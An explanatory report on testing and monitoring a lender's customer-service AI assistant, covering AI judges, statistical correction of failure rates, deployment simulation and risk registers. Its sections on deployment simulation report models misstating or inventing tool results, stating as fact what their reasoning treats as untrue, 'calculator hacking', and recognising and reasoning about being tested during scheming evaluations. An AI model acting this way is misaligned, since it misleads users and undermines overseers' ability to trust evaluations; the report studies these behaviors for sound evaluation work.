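Even an alert reviewer will miss a fluent false answer if she has nothing to check it against. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give the example of a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. An AI judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the judge also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

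On a benchmark of similar claims, access to the source raised the judges' *balanced accuracy* from about 0.57 to about 0.78. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Judges that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not close the gap. In another test, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as judges given all of it. The lender's reviewers, human or AI, therefore need the policy that applied on the day and the relevant facts about the customer's account, but probably not the whole policy manual.

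Source material can mislead a judge. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested judges on answers that cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the text of the old and new standards, and in some runs also a record of which standards were still in force. For 24 answers, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record, so it listed the old standard as current. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors from the texts alone, but only 1 when it also had the faulty record. For Claude Opus 4.5, the count fell from 17 to 9. With a correct record, the judges caught nearly every error, but simply looking up each standard in the record would have done the same. If the lender gives its judge a list of current policy pages and someone forgets to update it, the judge may pass answers based on pages the list wrongly shows as current.

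Some harms appear only when many outputs are compared. Suppose the assistant volunteers the payment plan in 60% of its answers to customers who write fluent English and in 40% of its answers to everyone else. Every answer may be accurate and polite, so the lender can find the disparity only by recording which group each customer belongs to and comparing the rates. The lender would need about 100 answers from each group to detect a gap this large, and about 3,800 from each to tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 3%.

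### AI judges against human experts

Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used AI judges. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83, in the 13 studies they examined for it. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the 10 studies that reported it. Judges generally did better on narrow tasks with explicit criteria than on open-ended ones. Agreement also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

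Agreement between judges and humans also varies in other work. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge deciding whether reported software flaws matched known ones agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 cases. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, and found kappas from 0.56 to 0.75. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than the best judge alone. The vote's agreement with the consensus on individual rubric questions ranged from 0.34 to 0.97, so an average can hide much weaker agreement on some questions.

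Human experts are not a perfect standard either. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of AI judges agreed with the expert panels more closely than a second set of human panels did, though the second set scored only 30 cases.

Overall agreement is a misleading measure of a judge when failures are rare. If 1.3% of the lender's answers are wrong, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect reviewer 98.7% of the time. The lender instead needs to know the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of acceptable outputs it passes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested answers to legal questions, reports enough detail to calculate both. Its judge agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time, with a calculated kappa of 0.74, sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 85%. That may be good enough when 28% of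 answers are wrong, as in that study. At the lender, where 98.7% of answers are acceptable, the same judge would wrongly flag about 15% of the acceptable ones.

Judges also have biases that a firm can partly avoid. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It persisted without a rubric, and naming the models reduced it only slightly, so the likely cause is a shared style or a shared idea of a good answer. Longer answers also ranked higher.

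It is less clear how much this matters for pass-or-fail verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. The study shows that judges disagree in ways that favor their own answers, but it doesn't show which judge is right because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. A sensible precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the assistant. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarizes several studies in which judges favored models from their own family or models that behaved like them.

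### An audit whose judge had no human check

Firms sometimes check one AI judge with another, but an audit can also grade outputs with fixed rules. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) tested the small language model that Apple builds into its devices and opens to outside developers, and graded most of the tasks this way. The model gave a confident answer 69% of the time on 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that does not exist. The rules identified cautious replies by looking for phrases on a list, so they could have missed a reply that challenged the premise in unusual words.

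No such rule can determine whether a summary is faithful to its source. For 310 summarization tasks, Pandey and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and it rated 86.2% of the Apple model's summaries as faithful. A second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with the first 88% of the time. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that no person checked either judge's ratings.

An agreement of 88% is weaker evidence than it sounds. If both judges passed about 86% of summaries, they would agree on 76% by chance, and kappa would be about 0.5. Even with a higher kappa, the judges could share a bias, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that agreement does not reveal shared biases. Consistent verdicts are not enough either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose verdicts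 were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of human raters. The 86.2% is provisional until people have read some of the summaries.

The audit's strongest result, which does not depend on the judge, is that neither a user nor a reviewer could have reliably spotted the model's confident wrong answers from their style. The researchers compared 858 right and 2,161 wrong answers that the model had given with high confidence, using 15 features that a user can see, such as length and hedging. A classifier that used these features scored 0.55 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

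### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If the lender knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the failure rate that the judge reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The judge flags some real failures and, by mistake, some acceptable outputs:

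flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(Lee and colleagues estimate the share of *correct* answers, so their sensitivity is the specificity here and vice versa. A firm that borrows their code for failure rates has to swap the two.)

Suppose that in one month human reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 20,000 answers to customers who cannot pay. The judge reads the other 19,000 and flags 570, or 3%. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the true failure rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%, which is about 244 failures. The judge catches 195 and misses 49. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 18,756 acceptable answers, or 375, so only about a third of the flagged answers are real failures.

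The judge is still very useful for finding failures. Someone who reads the 570 flagged answers will find about 195 failures, compared with about 7 in 570 answers drawn at random. But if the lender counted every flag as a failure, its reported failure rate would be more than double the true rate.

The formula also gives a negative rate if the judge flags fewer than 2% of the answers, which can happen by chance or because the judge's specificity on these answers is higher than the lender thought. No correction can recover the true rate from a check that flags nothing, like the one Zhang and colleagues describe.

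### Uncertainty in the judge's own error rates

The figures of 80% and 98% have to come from somewhere. Say the judge also reads the 1,000 answers that the human reviewers read. The reviewers found 10 failures, and the judge flags 8 of them. It also flags 20 of the 990 acceptable answers. If the resulting sensitivity and specificity were exact, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1.0% to 1.6%. But they are estimates from a small sample, and the variance of the corrected rate has to include all three sources of error:

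variance ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate among the n answers that only the judge read, t is the corrected rate, and se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The reviewers' sample contains m₀ acceptable answers and m₁ failures. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the interval runs from about 0.03% to 2.7%, which is between almost no wrong answers and about 540 a month.

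Most of this width comes from uncertainty about the specificity. When false alarms outnumber real failures, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate has a large effect on the corrected failure rate. If the specificity were 98.5%, the true failure rate would be 1.9%, and if it were 97.5%, the true rate would be 0.6%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a similar problem with 48 human-checked cases for each of two conditions. After correction, the interval for the difference between them ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, too wide to support any conclusion.

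A judge's error rates measured on one system may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge biology answers from two smaller models. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying one set of error rates to both models can make the worse one look like the better one, with a confidence interval that appears to confirm it. The lender should therefore have people read a new sample whenever it changes the assistant's model.

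### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a small human-labeled sample with many machine labels in a different way. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the machine's average on the large set and subtract its average error on the small one:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the small set − human rate on the small set)

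At the lender, the judge flags 3.0% of the 19,000 answers. In the sample of 1,000, it flags 2.8%, while the reviewers find failures in 1.0%. The estimated failure rate is therefore 3.0% − (2.8% − 1.0%) = 1.2%. The method does not need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, and its estimate is correct on average even if the judge is poor.

A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise than one from the human verdicts alone. A later version therefore multiplies both of the judge's rates by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a suitable λ always prevents this loss of precision. The best value for the lender is about 0.27. All four methods in this table use the same 1,000 human verdicts, and the margins are rough because the sample contains only 10 failures.

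| Method | Estimated failure rate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | 1.0% | ±0.62 points |
| Correction formula | 1.3% | ±1.22 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.2% | ±0.94 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 1.1% | ±0.55 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula in large samples. The proof assumes that the human-labeled outputs are a random draw from the same traffic. Lee and colleagues object that they often aren't. If the lender fills its human-labeled set with answers that customers complained about, prediction-powered inference will give a biased result, but the correction formula won't as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for those answers as for the rest.

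In this example, the judge's 19,000 verdicts narrow the margin about as much as 270 more human readings would. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, the verdicts would replace about 2,000 readings. Before the lender pays for more verdicts, it should probably look at what the false alarms have in common and rewrite the judge's instructions. It would then have to measure the judge's error rates again.

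## Testing on real use before and after release

The lender can test the assistant with questions its testers invent, questions customers asked in the past, or questions customers are asking now. Before a first launch, the testers may have only the questions they invent. They can design these to expose serious failures that customers' usual questions seldom trigger, but the failure rate on such questions doesn't reliably predict the rate customers will experience.

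OpenAI regularly tests new models on "Challenging Prompts", requests that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares the results with rates in live use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the challenging prompts about harassment, while about 0.06% of its live replies contained harassment. A gap is expected because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty. The bigger problem is that no single factor converts test rates into live rates. GPT-5.4 failed more often on the challenging prompts about violence than on those about sexual content (17% against 7%), but in live use forbidden sexual content was eight times as common as forbidden violence. It passed every challenging prompt about non-violent crime, but about 11 of every 100,000 live replies still failed in that category.

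### When a test looks like a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as coming from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Most clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

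A model that can recognize a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, so the researchers had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 monitor the model's written reasoning. In tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals), GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Nearly all of the cases in testing came from one test, "Sabotage safety eval", and eight of the fifteen scheming tests produced none, so the average overstates how often this happens in a typical test. The monitoring copy also judged that such reasoning influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more in tests than in real use, but the researchers did not test how much the failure rate would change without the clues that revealed the tests.

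The lender's testers can avoid some of these clues by copying how customers write. A real customer is more likely to type "cant pay til 28th is that ok" than to ask which options are available to borrowers in financial difficulty.

### Replaying past conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI announced Deployment Simulation, a method for testing an unreleased model on real conversations, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after that message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. AI judges then count the known kinds, and the resulting rates are the forecast of how often each will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same judges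 score real conversations with it so the researchers can check the forecast.

Because the new model writes only one reply per conversation, no later message responds to something the old model said. However, the method can miss failures that develop over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 behaviors. Eleven involved harmful content or conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered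 new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the outcome, though not made entirely before release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main comparison was how well simulated forecasts and challenging prompts predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common. It covered nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed a single prompt, so the test could not indicate a direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. Over all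 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16. The simulation looks better on all three counts, but its lead is smaller on the last two.

OpenAI gives the median error in the forecast rates as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or about 7. Some errors were far larger. These are five of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

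| Behavior | Previous model, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A firm could skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Overall, this assumption was about as accurate as the simulation. The simulation came closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A firm doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

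Still, a firm that assumes a new model will behave like the previous one gets no warning of changes. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as its predecessor. It also predicted that invented facts would fall by half, but they rose. A firm that sees a large change in a forecast should probably read the underlying replies before acting on it.

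The simulation forecast rates more accurately than the challenging prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of content. The result is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not call it confirmatory because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

### An unexpected behavior

*Calculator hacking*, in the table's last row, is when a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. It appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. Their automated audit later found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release.

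This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the behavior was common and the researchers already knew it existed. The audit of live GPT-5.4 conversations found no new misalignments. The researchers conclude that any new misalignment occurs in no more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, which one success with a common behavior does not establish.

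OpenAI says the method, as tested, cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A lender worried about one disastrous answer in 10 million would still need people to deliberately try to provoke it.

### Simulating tools

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. Because the model was the same, any difference from the live rates had to come from the test environment or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the environment, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. The lender should therefore replay questions through the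 whole deployed system, with its filters, prompts and policy pages, rather than through the model alone.

Replaying past conversations is harder when the assistant uses tools. If the lender's assistant can look up accounts and move payment dates, replaying October's questions in December will return different balances and could postpone a real customer's payment. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses. It tested this method on about 120,000 records of coding work by its employees' AI agents, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. The second model was given the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

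A judge model then compared a real record with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is close to chance. The judge and the tool simulator were both GPT-5.4, though, and a model may overlook flaws that are natural to its own writing. A convincing record also does not guarantee an accurate forecast. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding traffic, the misbehavior rates were barely within the margin of error of the real ones.

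### Firms and outsiders without logs

A firm that has not launched yet has no conversations to replay, and outside auditors rarely get access to a firm's logs. WildChat, a public dataset of 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024, is a partial substitute. Participants got free use of older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their conversations.

Williams and colleagues had each of three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The rates of behaviors in these replies differed from the rates in live use by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent traffic. Comparing the WildChat replies also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

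*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 behaviors. Its forecasts were usually right about which failures were common and which were rare, but the margin of error was wide, with 95% of them falling within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. For six behaviors linked to tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme misses may account for much of that, because the average error across all eight misalignment behaviors, including those six, was a factor of 3.6. When the judge could not see the model's private reasoning, which outsiders rarely see, the average rose only to 4.0, but errors for hidden uncertainty were about three times as large.

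Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models in both rankings, the results closely matched those from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations. But the judge was an OpenAI model, and the researchers had no live data from the other companies to check the rates against.

For the lender, WildChat would be a weak substitute. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample have only one or two user messages, and few are likely to concern missed loan payments. Before its first launch, the lender would probably learn more from emails and call transcripts in which customers asked human staff the same questions.

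### Monitoring after release

Once the assistant is live, the lender can measure its failure rate on real traffic, but there are few settled rules for doing so. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with over 250 participants. Participants were still asking how often to monitor and whether "continuous" really means continuous. The question of what should trigger a new evaluation came from one of the papers.

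Checking a periodic sample is the most direct method. Suppose that each month the lender reads 300 answers to customers who cannot pay, and the normal failure rate is 2%, so it expects 6 failures. If it investigates whenever it finds 11 or more, it will raise a false alarm about once every two years. If the failure rate doubles to 4%, it has about a 66% chance of noticing in the first month and 88% within two months. Rao and colleagues report that firms often lack the baselines and thresholds such an alarm needs. They also lack reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, or get them late.

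Complaints cost less to collect and sometimes reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but they are useless for estimating a failure rate. One workshop participant noted that users tend to answer pop-up surveys only when they are unhappy. The lender's most serious failure may produce few complaints, because a customer who reads that no payment plan exists has no reason to doubt it.

A *drift alarm* compares current traffic with an earlier period and alerts staff when the difference passes a limit. It might track the share of questions about missed payments, the length of answers, or the share of answers that an AI judge flags. If questions about missed payments rise from 2% to 4% of traffic, the lender knows that last month's sample no longer represents its customers, but it doesn't know whether the answers have become worse. Answers can also become wrong without any change in the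 questions, for example when a policy page is out of date.

Staff also have to allow for ordinary variation. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median behavior, the misbehavior rate varied more while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may have caused some of this variation. If the lender compares only the week before a release with the week after it, it could easily mistake a normal fluctuation for an effect of the new model.

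The lender should also retest whenever the model, the prompt or a policy page changes. It can ask the old and new versions the same recent questions, so that differences between the questions don't affect the comparison. It should use the same rubric and AI judge before and after release, and have people recheck the judge's grading of the new version. If it changes the judge and the assistant at the same time, it cannot tell which change affected the failure rate.

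### The EU's monitoring duty

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* gives the amended text of the EU's rule on monitoring "high-risk" AI systems. Providers, roughly the firms that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyze data on its performance throughout its lifetime. They must use the data to check that the system still meets the law's requirements, and they must follow a written monitoring plan. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. Monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, but Article 72 sets no sample size, frequency or maximum failure rate.

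Firms that use a high-risk system have lighter duties, which take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. They must monitor the system's operation, report risks to the provider and the authorities, and keep logs for at least six months, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. Under the text at activemind.legal, financial institutions fulfill the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial-services law. The lender's assistant probably isn't high-risk as long as it only answers questions, but a system that scored customers' creditworthiness generally would be.

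### How much output firms review

The best-known figures come from McKinsey's 2025 report *The state of AI*. Among respondents whose organizations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said employees reviewed 20% or less. McKinsey collected the answers in July 2024, so they are more than two years old.

In the latest survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked whether firms had determined how and when outputs need human validation. Firms that reported large profits from AI were more likely to have done so, but the survey gives no new figure for the share of output reviewed.

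Other 2026 surveys are narrower. Salivio's *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 27% of 75 senior UK marketing leaders always reviewed AI output before using it, while 12% rarely or almost never did. In a poll of over 1,000 employed US adults by Resume Now, a résumé-writing service, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output (CPA Practice Advisor, *AI Slop Survey*, 2026). This poll measures workers' habits rather than company policy. Reviews may also miss many errors. NP Digital's *Does Human Review Actually Fix AI Content Inaccuracies?* (2026) found that most of the 100 companies surveyed said they always reviewed AI content, yet their reviews caught few inaccuracies and users reported errors that reviewers had missed. This evidence is weak because the sample is small and NP Digital is a marketing agency.

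The share of answers a firm reviews is also a crude measure of how carefully it checks its system. At one minute per answer, the lender would need about 100 full-time staff to read all 1,000,000 of its monthly answers. A random sample of 600 covers 0.06% of them, which would put the lender among the firms that check the least, but the lender would learn more about its failure rate from that sample than from reading the 200,000 easiest answers.

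In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, a survey of about 500 organizations, 74% of respondents called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, but only about 8% of organizations reported an AI-related incident. Some of the others may have had incidents they did not detect.

### The privacy cost

Testing on real use requires a person or an AI system to read what customers wrote. Customers who cannot pay may mention an illness, a divorce or a lost job, and they probably don't expect a tester to see it. Deleting names helps but doesn't make the text anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research on how timestamps and details of activity can help outsiders identify a user. If an AI judge reviews the conversations, employees read fewer of them, but the lender still has to store and process them.

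Protecting privacy can also make the sample less representative. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, after software had removed identifying information. They left out temporary chats and business accounts, as well as conversations with attached files, which their software could not process. Their forecasts therefore apply best to the remaining conversations. If the lender offers a similar choice and customers in financial trouble opt out more often than others, its sample will contain too few of the conversations it most needs to check. It can check for this by comparing how often customers with and without missed payments opt out, which requires only counts, not anyone's messages.

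## The risk file: what is written down, and whether it is accurate

The lender needs to settle how many wrong answers it will accept before it can decide whether 6 in 300 are too many. That number belongs in the risk file, along with the reasons for it and the name of whoever is responsible. Firms tend to build the file in roughly the same order, starting with a list of all their AI systems and ending with a signed approval of one of them. The systems keep changing, so a file that was accurate when written can become inaccurate.

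### The inventory and the risk tier

An *inventory* lists every AI system the firm uses. A central compliance team normally keeps it, and the departments that use the systems supply the entries. The firm uses it to decide which systems to examine, so a system missing from the list may go untested and have no owner. Bank regulators have long expected banks to keep a similar list of their financial models.

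The lender's inventory might include the assistant, a model that scores loan applications, a fraud detector and a tool that screens job applicants. Each entry should describe the model's use as well as the model itself, because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) lists five parts of a use, drawn from earlier research: its purpose, the AI capability involved, the field, the organization that deploys it and the people it affects. For the assistant, these are answering account questions, writing text, consumer credit, the lender and its borrowers.

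An inventory goes out of date when a department buys a tool without telling anyone, or when a supplier adds an AI feature to software the firm already has. The compliance team can catch some of these cases by comparing the list with invoices and network records. It is less likely to notice when a supplier replaces the model behind a product but keeps the name.

Next, compliance staff give each system a *risk tier*, usually based on a questionnaire the product team fills in. The tier determines how much testing the system needs and how senior the approver must be, so product teams have a reason to make their systems sound harmless. Compliance staff can discourage this by picking a few low-tier systems at random each quarter and filling in the questionnaire themselves.

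The law sets some risk tiers. The EU's AI Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, according to the National Law Review. A provider may still conclude that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, keeps the provider's duty to document that conclusion before release, and national authorities should be able to request the document. This exception generally doesn't cover credit-scoring models, because it excludes systems that profile people.

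The lender's assistant isn't on the EU's list, but the lender should still put it in a high tier in its own system, since a wrong answer can lead to a default. Tiers become outdated when the use changes. An assistant that only gave opening hours at launch may be able to move payment dates a year later. The lender can require a new questionnaire whenever someone gives the assistant a new tool or opens it to a new group of customers.

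### The impact assessment

An *impact assessment* is a written analysis, usually made before deployment, of whom a system could harm and how. The product team typically writes it with legal and compliance staff, and managers use it to decide whether to launch the system and on what conditions. The team also needs to talk to people who know the customers. For example, staff who take calls about missed payments may know that few callers use the phrase "payment plan" and that some are too ashamed to ask twice. An engineer could easily overlook these facts, and both make a wrong first answer more harmful.

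Under Article 27 of the AI Act, a lender that uses a high-risk system to assess people's creditworthiness will have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The EU's AI Office must provide a template questionnaire. Where this assessment overlaps with the lender's data protection impact assessment, the 2026 amendment allows the lender to refer to the latter or copy in the relevant parts. This will avoid duplicate work, but a data protection assessment may contain little about a customer whom the model wrongly rejects using lawful data.

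Impact assessments can be too long for the people who have to act on them. Bogucka and colleagues gave 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public either a full report or a short card about a proposed AI system. They then asked each person to write an email supporting or opposing the system. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

The experiment applies to an executive who has to make a recommendation, but not to an auditor who later has to check the reasoning, so a firm probably needs both documents. Bogucka and colleagues also cite a study in which people found a short model card easier to understand than a long one but trusted the AI slightly less. Whether the lower trust is a drawback depends on how trustworthy the AI was.

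An impact assessment is a forecast, and it becomes outdated once the firm has evidence of how people use the system. After a few months, the lender should compare its assessment with the logs and complaints. If it expected customers to ask about payment plans after missing a payment, but most ask beforehand, it has probably misjudged both who is at risk and when.

### One entry in the risk register

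The *risk register* lists the risks the firm has identified, each with an owner, a rating, a safeguard and a status. The product team writes it and compliance staff challenge it. The firm uses it to decide what to test and what to fix first. The lender's entry for wrong payment terms might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant tells a customer who cannot pay that no payment plan exists, or gives the wrong terms |
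| Possible harm | The customer doesn't apply, and defaults on a loan she could have kept up |
| Exposure | About 20,000 answers a month |
| Causes | An outdated policy page, unusual wording in the question, or confusion with another type of loan |
| Safeguard | The assistant answers only from the current policy page, links to it and offers a transfer to staff |
| Owner | The head of customer support, by name |
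| Test before release | Two reviewers judge answers to 500 questions from past emails and calls |
| Threshold for release | At most 1 wrong answer in 500 |
| Test after release | Reviewers read 300 random answers to customers who cannot pay each month |
| Threshold for action | At 4 or more wrong answers, staff take over these questions until the team has repaired the fault |
| Individual errors | Staff contact the customer and correct the answer |
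| Review | Every quarter, and after any change to the model, prompt, policy page or loan terms |

One wrong answer in 500 gives an upper confidence bound of about 1% on the error rate, at least for questions like those in the test. A sample of 300 with no errors would give about the same bound with less reading. But an assistant that gets only one in 1,000 answers wrong would fail the shorter test 26% of the time, compared with 9% for the longer one.

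The monthly threshold balances the risk of stopping the assistant needlessly against the risk of letting it run when it fails too often. If the true failure rate is 0.3%, the lender will stop the assistant by chance about once in six years. If the rate is 2%, the lender has an 85% chance of stopping it in the first month. An alarm set at 11 failures, like the one in the earlier monitoring example, detects a rise above a usual rate of 2%. The threshold of 4 is based instead on the failure rate the lender is willing to tolerate, which may be much lower than the usual rate.

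The lender should set these thresholds before it sees any results. If the team chooses one after finding 6 failures in October, it will be tempted to choose 7 so that October falls below it.

Many register entries are too vague to test. An entry might give the risk as "inaccurate responses", the safeguard as "human oversight" and the status as "ongoing", and no test result could contradict it. More specific entries become inaccurate when the owner leaves the firm, an engineer turns off a safeguard that slows the system down, or the team marks a risk as reduced after installing a safeguard without testing whether it works.

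### Failure modes and effects analysis

Teams often use *failure modes and effects analysis*, a method from aerospace engineering, to fill the register and rank its entries. They go through the system step by step and list how each step could fail, the cause and effect of each failure, and the checks that might catch it. For example, the step that retrieves a policy page in the lender's assistant could return last year's page, and the assistant would then deny that a plan exists.

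The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection, where 10 means that the firm is least likely to catch it. Multiplying the three ratings gives a *risk priority number*, and the team starts with the highest. Suppose the lender rates two failures as follows:

Denying a payment plan: 9 × 2 × 5 = 90

Giving the wrong opening hours: 3 × 6 × 5 = 90

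The scores are equal, but one failure can push a customer into default while the other causes a wasted trip. The ratings are only rankings, so a severity of 9 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad. If an occurrence of 2 stands for 10 customers a month and a 6 stands for 1,000, the lender is treating 10 possible defaults as equivalent to 1,000 wasted trips. It might defend that trade-off if it had considered it, but here the trade-off results only from multiplying the ratings.

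The detection rating causes another problem. If the lender starts separately sampling answers to customers who cannot pay, it might lower that rating for the first failure from 5 to 3. The score would drop from 90 to 54, but the assistant would mislead as many customers as before unless the lender acted on what it found.

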